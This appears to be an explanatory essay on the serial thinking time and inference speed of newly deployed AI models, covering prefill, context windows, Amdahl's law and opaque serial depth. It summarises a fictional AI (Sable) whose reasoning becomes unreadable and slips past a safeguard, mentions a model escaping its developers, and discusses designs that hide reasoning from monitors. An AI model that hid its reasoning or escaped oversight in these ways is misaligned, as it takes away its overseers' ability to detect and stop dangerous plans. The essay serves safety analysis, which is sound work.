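# How much serial thinking time and inference speed limit a newly deployed AI

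## The idea of an instant decision and the terms needed to test it

An AI language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes time to calculate its answers. Some of the calculation can run all at once across thousands of processors, but the rest has to run in order because each step needs the result of the one before. How long the ordered part takes in a newly deployed system affects how quickly AI could move from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and whether people would have time to notice a dangerous plan and stop it.

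People who discuss advanced AI often assume that a new system would settle on a plan with almost no delay. In the strong form of this assumption, the system takes in all the available information and settles on a plan as soon as it is switched on. The purest version is in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, where a soldier from the future recalls that the military computer Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond". The serious sources for the idea make narrower claims, mostly about how fast a machine could think, which is a separate question from how much thinking a plan would need.

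### Where the idea comes from

The usual name for a fast mind, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise the relevant chapter.

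Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, according to the passage, though a half-second fall would stretch to about 83 minutes at that speed. At a million times human speed, the emulation does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. It still goes through the same steps as the slower mind it copies, so a hard enough problem would take it a long time.

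The other half of the assumption, that the AI takes in all the information, resembles what Bostrom calls a content overhang. An AI with high ability but little knowledge might learn a great deal very quickly by processing a large store of data. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay against Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff, objects that the speed of this learning matters less than the time researchers need to build a system capable of it. That is a fair point about AI development, but it doesn't address how fast a finished system can read. One reader makes a more relevant point in a comment under the essay, that data about a world without the agent may help the agent less than data from its own interactions with the world.

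Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares use hardware speeds to estimate how much faster than a person a machine could think. Their estimate appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If doing the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in series, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They consider the thousand very generous to the brain, but concede that it covers only the information a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many operations that computation needs, though they would be surprised if it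 took well over a thousand more in series.

This may well be right as a claim about what physics permits, but it does not describe how current AI runs. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post responding to comparisons of this kind, gives an estimate for the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but by this estimate a large model could produce only about 50 pieces of text a second in sequence, or one every 20 milliseconds, which is about twenty million ticks. Newer hardware and software have changed that rate, but nobody can infer a deployed system's speed from the speed of its transistors.

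### A version that takes sixteen hours

Yudkowsky and Soares's book also tells a story in which the AI gets much more time. A company called Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable and runs it overnight for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. Its task is to solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes by the makers of a video version, quotes these figures with page numbers. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same figures and adds that Sable puts roughly 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and the rest on acquiring knowledge and refining its own methods of thinking. During the run, Sable's thoughts drift into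 something like a new language, and a safeguard that should raise an alarm fails to do so. Sable's plans depend on what it works out during the night, so even in this story the AI does not start with everything decided.

AI in Context did not find some of Sable's abilities in the most powerful models of the day, but considered them plausible within a few years. Sable reasons in vectors of 16,384 numbers, while ordinary models reason in words. Its 200,000 chips form a single mind with shared memories. In the video version, Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies.

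The sixteen hours are not a minimum, either. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and skipped straight to superintelligence. They consider this entirely plausible, but the page gives no estimate of how long the self-improvement would take.

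### How a new model works through a task

To illustrate the terms, suppose a family gives a newly deployed model a folder of recipes and the replies of forty guests, and asks for a menu and a cooking timetable for a dinner on Saturday.

"Newly deployed" means that the developers have finished training the model and put it into use. Training set its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, and in ordinary use those no longer change. The model therefore knows a lot about cooking, but it knows about events after its training data ended only if it reads about them. If a cousin turned vegetarian last month, the folder has to include that news. The model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at one time, starts out empty apart from any standing instructions from the operator. Sable is an exception because it has a long-term memory and keeps learning as it works.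 A good part of "all available information" went into the model during a long training run, but the contents of the folder did not.

The model handles text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers of the network, and it produces the next token. In the reading stage, called prefill, the whole input is already available, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. The writing stage, called decode, is serial because the model uses each token it produces in producing the next. For example, a model planning a meal has to pick the main course before it can pick a dessert to go with it.

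Latency is the time one result takes, and it is almost all that matters to the family waiting for its menu. The company running the model also cares about throughput, the total output per second across all users. Ten thousand copies can write ten thousand menus in the time it takes to write one, but the first family gets its menu no sooner. *Superintelligence 5* draws a similar contrast using people looking for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one would.

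Sable's sixteen-hour run represents far more thinking when measured by total throughput than by the length of a single line of thought. At a hundred vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips, the run produces over a trillion vectors. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with fourteen thousand years of human thought, counting a vector as one English word and assuming a person who thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. Most of that total comes from the number of chips. If each chip carries one line of thought, each line is about 5.8 million vectors long, and the same person would get through that many words in thirty days. Sharing memories between chips does not lengthen these lines, because every step still takes a hundredth of a second. The book allows that a vector may hold more than a word, in which case both the fourteen thousand years and the thirty days would grow. But at one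 word per vector, each line of Sable's thought runs about thirty times faster than a person's, far less than 10,000 times.

The critical path of a task is its longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the shortest time in which anyone can finish. For the dinner, those steps are reading the replies, choosing the dish, assembling it and baking it. Somebody can write the place cards in the meantime, but writing them faster won't make the meal any earlier.

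### What "at once" can mean

With these terms it is possible to pull apart three claims that tend to travel together.

One possibility is that training already fixed the decision. Perhaps the model leans so strongly towards lasagne for large parties that it would propose lasagne whatever the folder contained. In that case it deliberates very little on the day, and the time that went into the choice was training time. Training could produce a harmful disposition in the same way. But training cannot supply details that depend on new facts, such as which guests are coming or, for a model trying to escape its developers, which computers it can reach this week.

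Another possibility is that the model reaches its decision in a single forward pass. It reads the folder, and the computation that produces the first token of its answer also picks the dish. The delay is the reading time plus a fraction of a second. This would be close to instant in the everyday sense, but the model must do all its thinking in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

Alternatively, the model may deliberate at length but quickly. It writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer, in which it tries a menu, rejects it because of the nut allergy, tries another and checks whether everything fits in the oven. The delay is then the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. At 50 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens of reasoning take ten minutes.

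A real decision can combine a leaning from training, a first guess made in one forward pass, and extended reasoning. The evidence for each is different. Faster transistors shorten both a forward pass and a chain of thought, but they don't affect whether one pass is enough to plan a dinner or an escape. A model that answers immediately may have solved the problem in one pass, or it may already have had the answer.

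### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. In the programs of the time, about 40% of executed instructions went to "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to be inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl (1967) estimated that this overhead alone would limit total speed to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors handled the rest.

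The original paper has no equations. The usual statement of what engineers now call Amdahl's law is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) describes a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the whole program would run at most four times faster.

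Suppose the dinner would take a person ten hours, not counting the shopping, with nine hours spent reading, comparing and planning and one hour baking the lasagne. If a model does the thinking a hundred times faster, p is 0.9 and s is 100, so the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. The thinking takes 5.4 minutes, but the lasagne still bakes for an hour. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise the speedup to 10.

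*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies the law to accelerated minds through an analogy with a room in the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people inside the room experience a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speedup, and whatever they need from the outside world becomes the bottleneck. The essay nonetheless suggests that people who doubt the value of speedups are implicitly picturing a crippled tool like this room and overlooking how a fast mind differs from it.

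Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the task is fixed. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that the sequential share can become negligible when problems are scaled up. If planning takes almost no time, the family might have the model compare a thousand menus instead of the three a person would have compared, which might make dinner better but wouldn't make it earlier.

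## How fast and how much a model can read

Reading the folder takes the model less time than any other part of its work on the family's dinner. The recipes and the forty replies might come to 20,000 tokens, and a large rack of current chips can process that many in a few hundredths of a second. The same rack could process all of English Wikipedia in about two hours. Reading is where an AI comes closest to taking in everything at once, though a model that has processed a text cannot necessarily use what was in it.

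### Prefill step by step

Before the first layer of the network, the software turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. For example, computing token 500's vector in layer 3 requires the layer 2 vectors of tokens 1 to 500, but not the layer 3 vector of token 499. The layers therefore have to run in order, but within a layer the hardware can work on all the input tokens together. It can't do this for the output tokens during decode, because each one depends on the tokens generated before it.

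*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic. Chips have to fetch a model's weights from memory before using them, and in prefill one fetch serves every token of the input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Moving the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one input of 8,000 tokens takes about 1 millisecond. With a hundred such inputs, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, while moving the data takes hardly any longer.

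Prefill also produces a key-value cache, a record that the chips store for every token and every layer. The model uses this cache during decode so that it does not have to process the input again for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 gigabytes for a million.

### A million tokens in about a second

Large models often use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion of them needs 2 × 10^11 operations to read one token and 2 × 10^17 to read a million. Epoch AI lists the rack at 720 PFLOP/s, or 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second, when it uses four-bit numbers (the FP4 format). Real installations fall short of their listed maximum. At 30% of that maximum, the rack reads a million tokens in 0.93 seconds.

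The assumption that chips do arithmetic at 30% of their listed speed is probably too cautious. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the version before K2.6, by comparing predicted and actual delays before the first output token and between later ones. The best fit put the chips at 65% of their listed speed, which would cut the time to read a million tokens to 0.43 seconds. Epoch also estimates that a rack serving K2.6 to many users writes about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so the rack must also read 3.2 million tokens a second. K2.6 has about 32 billion active parameters. A model with 100 billion would read proportionally slower, again at about a million tokens a second.

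English Wikipedia's articles contain roughly five billion words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so the encyclopedia is 6.3 to 8.3 billion tokens long. At 0.93 seconds per million tokens, the rack needs between 1 hour 36 minutes and 2 hours 9 minutes to read it, or 1 hour 43 minutes at the usual three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need 57 years.

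These figures leave out attention, the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it. A layer contains a number of attention heads working side by side. In each head, the chip compares a vector for the current token with the "key" of every earlier token, and the closeness of the match determines how much of that token's "value" it adds in. Epoch AI's formula for the cost is:

attention operations per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

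Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and value vectors. The attention arithmetic for each token grows with the context length, so the total grows with the square of the text's length, and a text twice as long needs four times as much.

Suppose the model in the example has 100 layers of 64 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each (invented but ordinary dimensions). For each new token, attention then requires about 3.3 million operations per earlier token. After 61,000 tokens, it requires more operations than the weights do. In a million-token input, the average token has half a million before it, so attention requires about eight times as many operations as the weights overall. If those operations also run at half speed, because attention usually needs more precise numbers, the million tokens take 16 seconds instead of one.

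A model can read Wikipedia in just under two hours if the operator splits it into pieces of 8,000 tokens, but takes about thirty hours if the pieces are a million tokens long. Short pieces are faster because each token has access only to its own piece, which also means the model never compares an article with most of the others. Forms of attention that need less compute can narrow the gap in reading time.

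Users seldom see speeds close to these. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, an independent testing firm's page of measurements, lists 231.55 seconds to the first token of the answer for Anthropic's leading model at its highest effort setting. Most of that delay is almost certainly thinking. The model writes about 103 tokens a second, so it could produce nearly 24,000 tokens of reasoning in that time. Ma and Patterson point out that long inputs and hidden reasoning both delay the first visible token, which makes this measure a poor guide to reading speed unless the tester separates the two.

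### How much fits in the window

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at one million, or about 1,500 A4 pages by its estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with input limited to 922,000, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* from the software directory TrustList. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same limits for the model's predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a combined limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output, according to AI Toolbox, a site about AI products.

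The usable space can be smaller. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model's own reasoning and output count towards the limit, so a model that thinks for a long time about a long document may run out of room. People without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens in Google's Gemini app. Long requests can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

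A context window of a million tokens is enough for most single tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that even 16,000 to 50,000 tokens can hold an elaborate literary work. But Wikipedia would fill 6,000 to 8,000 windows of a million tokens, and it is a small part of what people have written. Copies of the model could divide the reading, but each copy would then have read a different part.

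Summaries do not get around this very well. About seven million articles would fit into one window only if each summary averaged a seventh of a token. Summaries a tenth of the original length would still total about 670 million tokens, which the model would have to generate during decode. At 100 tokens a second, close to the rate Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, this would take one copy 77 days. Whoever orders the summaries must also guess in advance which details will matter.

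### Finding one fact and combining many

Even when a long text fits in the context window, models use some kinds of information in it much better than others. The easiest test is to find one fact hidden in a large amount of irrelevant text. In OpenAI's harder eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and their answers, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third. CodingFleet, which sells AI coding tools, reproduces scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 on its blog. The programmer Simon Willison reports the later scores of GPT-6 Astra.

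| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | not given | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | not given | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 100% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so its failures on the longest conversations came from their length. GPT-6 Astra shows almost none of that decline, at least when the task is to find and repeat a passage.

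Answers often depend on more than one passage. A model can learn what Aunt Ruth is allergic to from her reply alone. But if she is bringing a neighbour, and the neighbour's allergies are in another letter, the model has to find Ruth's letter to know that the other one matters. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared one-hop and two-hop questions like these in texts of up to a million characters (about 250,000 tokens), and gave credit only when both the answer and the supporting evidence were right. On one-hop questions, the best model, from the Gemini 3 family, scored 100% at every length, while GPT-5 fell to 94% at the longest. On two-hop questions, the same Gemini model scored 93% at the longest length, and other models lost more.

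To find out how many guests can eat the lasagne, the model needs all forty replies, and missing one could make the count wrong. Researchers call this kind of task aggregation. OOLONG-synth, a test from 2025, combines items from ten collections of classification tasks into one long document and asks questions about the totals. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, the standard long-context test from 2024, but not yet OOLONG. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used 174 tasks that required the model to aggregate records and then reason about the result. Accuracy stayed below 44% when the model reasoned directly over the full records. It was higher when a separate procedure first went through the same records, keeping a running tally of fixed size, and gave the model the total. Much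 of the difficulty was therefore in adding up what the model had read.

Models perform worse on longer inputs, even far below the limit of the window. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost about the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some lost only 5 to 15 more points by one million tokens, while others dropped sharply. *General Decision Models* (2026) found losses on much shorter texts. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing freely, dropped from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, all made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

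The difficulty of the questions matters as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder in several ways. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often do well on the easier versions, but their performance "uniformly crashes" as the questions get harder. Most runs limited output to 16,000 tokens, which may have cut short some reasoning that would have helped.

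Most of these aggregation and difficulty results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the needle scores show how fast such results go out of date. The one loose indication for GPT-6 Astra itself comes from Opper, a company that offers access to many models. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 81% for "long-context reasoning" without naming the test. If that score is typical, the model still finds passages more reliably than it reasons across them.

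A decision based on "all available information" looks much more like counting the lasagne eaters than like finding Ruth's allergy. Models get better at this kind of task by reasoning, which also takes time. In *ATLAS*, reasoning models scored higher than others at every length, and their scores fell less as the text grew. Part of taking in a long text therefore happens after prefill, in the chain of thought, which the model writes at decode speed.

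### Search, notes and further training

Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends putting all the material in the context window by default, but describes older methods that remain useful when it doesn't fit. In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the documents into passages and computes a vector for each, with similar vectors for passages that have similar meanings. It then computes a vector for each question and puts only the passages with the nearest vectors into the window, so the model can draw on a library of any size while reading only a few pages of it.

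This works well for Ruth's allergy if her letter resembles the question, but badly when nobody knows in advance which passages belong together. A letter saying that a cousin "has given up anything with a face" may not come up in a search for dietary requirements. An agent can search again with other words, or follow a lead from one document to the next, but each search depends on what the last one found, so the searches must run in series. Ma and Patterson add that retrieved passages lengthen the input, which delays the first token.

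A model can carry information from one session to another by writing down what it has learned in a file that a later session reads at the start. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of its current leading model, stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. On a version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, Willison reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software around the model, and 62.7% with the standard one. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. The harnesses may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much a model can lose when it has to start over each time.

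An operator can also save the key-value cache from an earlier reading and skip most of the prefill next time. This saves enough work that Google charges 95% less for cached input to Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But cached text still takes up room in the context window.

Further training puts information into the weights, where it takes up no room in the window. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading, because the calculation also has to run backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. One pass over Wikipedia would therefore take the example rack at least five hours, and longer at the higher precision that training normally needs. A single pass does not guarantee that the model can recall a given fact, and developers have to test whether the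 changes have damaged anything else. Leading models have already been trained on Wikipedia. The material a newly deployed model lacks is mostly recent or private.

### What nobody can read

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 with training data that ended on 18 May, so it was six months behind on the day of its release. It can catch up on published news quickly, but it cannot read a medical file it has no access to, or a spoken agreement that nobody wrote down. Much practical knowledge is also unwritten because the people who have it never needed to put it into words. For example, the only person who knows that a family's oven runs hot at the back may have stopped noticing it years ago.

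Nobody can look up information that does not exist yet, such as how an alloy will behave if no one has made it yet, or whether a particular guard will open a door when asked. An AI planning to act in the world also cannot look up how people and other systems will respond to its actions. It gets its first reliable data on that only after it begins to act.

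## What a model can decide in one pass, without written steps

By the end of prefill, the model has run the family's whole folder through its layers, and the same computation produces the first token of its answer. If that token determines what the forty guests will eat, the decision took hardly any longer than the reading. How much thinking can go into the decision depends on how many operations the network performs in sequence before it writes anything.

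### Why the number of steps is fixed

The example model has 100 layers, and every token goes through each of them once. The layers and hardware time per token are the same whether a user asks for the boiling point of water or for a way to seat forty guests at five tables without putting feuding cousins together. The model can't return to layer 1 with what it has worked out by layer 100.

A longer input doesn't help much. An input of 20,000 tokens gives the model far more room to work in parallel than a single sentence does, but the chain of layers is just as long. Information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text, so layer 40 can't use anything that layer 90 computed for an earlier token.

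When a 100-layer model writes a token, the result of layer 100 goes back in at layer 1, and another 100 layers can build on it. Such a model can run up to three million layers in sequence if it writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning.

### What circuit theory adds

Theorists study the same limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs "yes" if enough of its inputs are "yes", for example if at least ten guests can't eat nuts. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates. In a constant-depth circuit, the depth stays the same as the input grows, although the number of gates may increase.

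Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. In work from 2022 onwards, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, under certain assumptions about numerical precision. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer compute more. Roughly, a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can carry out any circuit of T gates.

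Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply this kind of result to planning. If some widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, including a standard form of planning in which each action changes the situation for the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

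It is much less clear how far this restricts any particular model, because the theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed context window. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that for inputs up to a maximum length C, a depth proportional to the logarithm of C is enough for some important problems. These include tracking a changing state, such as which dish is in which oven after a series of swaps. Doubling the maximum length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

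The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked circuit complexity specialists about arguments of this kind. The September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a comment in which Irving relays their shared view that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. A hundred layers may not be low enough. The theory gives a good reason to expect a limit, but locating it for a current model takes measurements.

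### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable step. To measure it, they break the computation into a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They then mark the points that people can interpret, normally the input and output tokens, and look for the longest chain of operations between them.

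Adding up the portions for forty guests has a depth of six, because a circuit can do it in six rounds of simultaneous additions. The first round adds twenty pairs, the second adds ten pairs of the results, and so on until one number is left. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition of depth uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table with an answer for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit.

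In practice nobody can search through all the possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds. They worked these out by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with T as the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
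| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's chain of more than 11,000. The smallest model has 26 layers with about 170 operations per layer, and most of those just add up the products in large matrix multiplications, so these numbers shouldn't be read as thousands of steps of reasoning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published a stricter version on its blog in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. It allows circuits of up to 10^26 gates, each of which may perform any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one.

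A model's tokens count as interpretable only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added new kinds of output or retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it garbles the model's reasoning. This test lets a developer calculate NLS depth before training starts, but it also means a low value doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

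For a standard transformer the formula is approximately:

NLS depth = L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors inside the network, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. The example model has 64 heads of 128 numbers each, so d is 8,192. Its NLS depth is about 7,900 for a text of a thousand tokens and 8,900 for a text of a million, so making the text a thousand times longer increases the depth by only 13%.

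Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same network, because Sheffield's rules count more computation as a single gate. Only comparisons under the same rules are therefore informative. Among open models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers, and it has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

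Some designs don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 of its depth from repeatedly rescaling small sets of sixteen numbers. This rescaling could hardly hide any thinking, and Sheffield and colleagues regard counting it as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3 is deeper because of how some of its layers carry information along the text. The researchers consider that a real increase, though probably less worrying than the same depth from extra layers.

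### Designs that hide more steps

A developer can get more hidden steps faster by changing the design. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing each token, so running the whole network four times gives four times the depth. Fortune (2026), following The Information, reported that OpenAI uses this method, also called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

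*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra loops three or four times. In the post's survey of published designs, which an AI model compiled, the number of loops falls as models get larger. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, while the largest model surveyed, with 20 billion, uses two. Looping a hundred times may therefore not be worth the computation in a large model, though nobody outside the leading companies seems to have tested it at their scale.

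The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that extra loops add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers do. The practical difference is that a developer can change the number of loops later. Huginn was trained mostly with fewer than 64 loops but can use 64 when it answers, and *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes adding loops to models that have already been through ordinary training. The developer can therefore choose how many steps the model takes per token, but each extra loop delays the token.

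The number of loops may also understate the depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another post from September 2026, describes a variant in which early loops on one token can read the cached results of later loops on the previous token. Information can then pass from later loops back to earlier ones, so the hidden chain grows with every token, regardless of what is written. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this variant would increase NLS depth very substantially. No public evidence shows that Astra uses it, and one commenter under the post argues that if it did, OpenAI's statements would be close to outright lies.

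Latent-reasoning designs drop the written token. In Meta's COCONUT (2024), the final vector from one pass becomes the input to the next. A vector can hold much more information than a token. In Gemma 3 1B, a token chosen from the vocabulary of 262,144 can carry 18 bits, while a vector of 1,152 sixteen-bit numbers holds 18,432. A thousand steps give a thousand times the depth of one pass but also take a thousand times as long, so the model saves time only if it needs fewer vectors than tokens. Sable, the fictional AI that reasons in vectors, has the same constraint.

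A model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on what counts as interpretable, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, instead of writing from left to right. Each pass gives the next its current guesses and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret the information passed between passes, the figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

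To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues reduced the vectors to the few most likely tokens at each position. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% did not lower the model's scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. More than 85% of the remaining tokens were recognisable as guesses at the final text or at nearby words. The researchers conclude that the lower figure is closer for this model, but warn that heavier training could make its successors harder to read.

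DiffusionGemma can still do some hidden work between passes. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning, it first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, then changed the answer to 8. An ordinary model cannot revise a token it has already produced. But when continuing a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before, DiffusionGemma could not guess more than one number ahead. It usually needs 12 to 16 passes for a block that would take an ordinary model 256, and that saving seems to depend on how much of the text it can work out in parallel.

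### What models solve without writing anything

Researchers can measure the limit directly by making a model answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, did this in late 2025 with 907 fairly easy competition math problems, most from contests for American and Hungarian school pupils. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, solved 45% of them with no written reasoning and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

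Greenblatt converted such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Opus 4.5's horizon was about three and a half minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are rough estimates that Opus 4.5 itself made for a typical strong contestant.

Meaningless text before the answer can raise a model's score. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Dots or dummy Latin worked about as well, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. This ability to benefit from extra text is fairly new. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens.

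Filler helps because the model can compute at those positions. *Reading Between the Dots* tested this on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the cached results at the filler positions were moved from one problem to another, the models gave the first problem's answer. In an ordinary transformer, filler adds room for parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of layers. It adds very little time because the model reads it during prefill. At the example rack's reading speed, 500 extra tokens take about half a millisecond.

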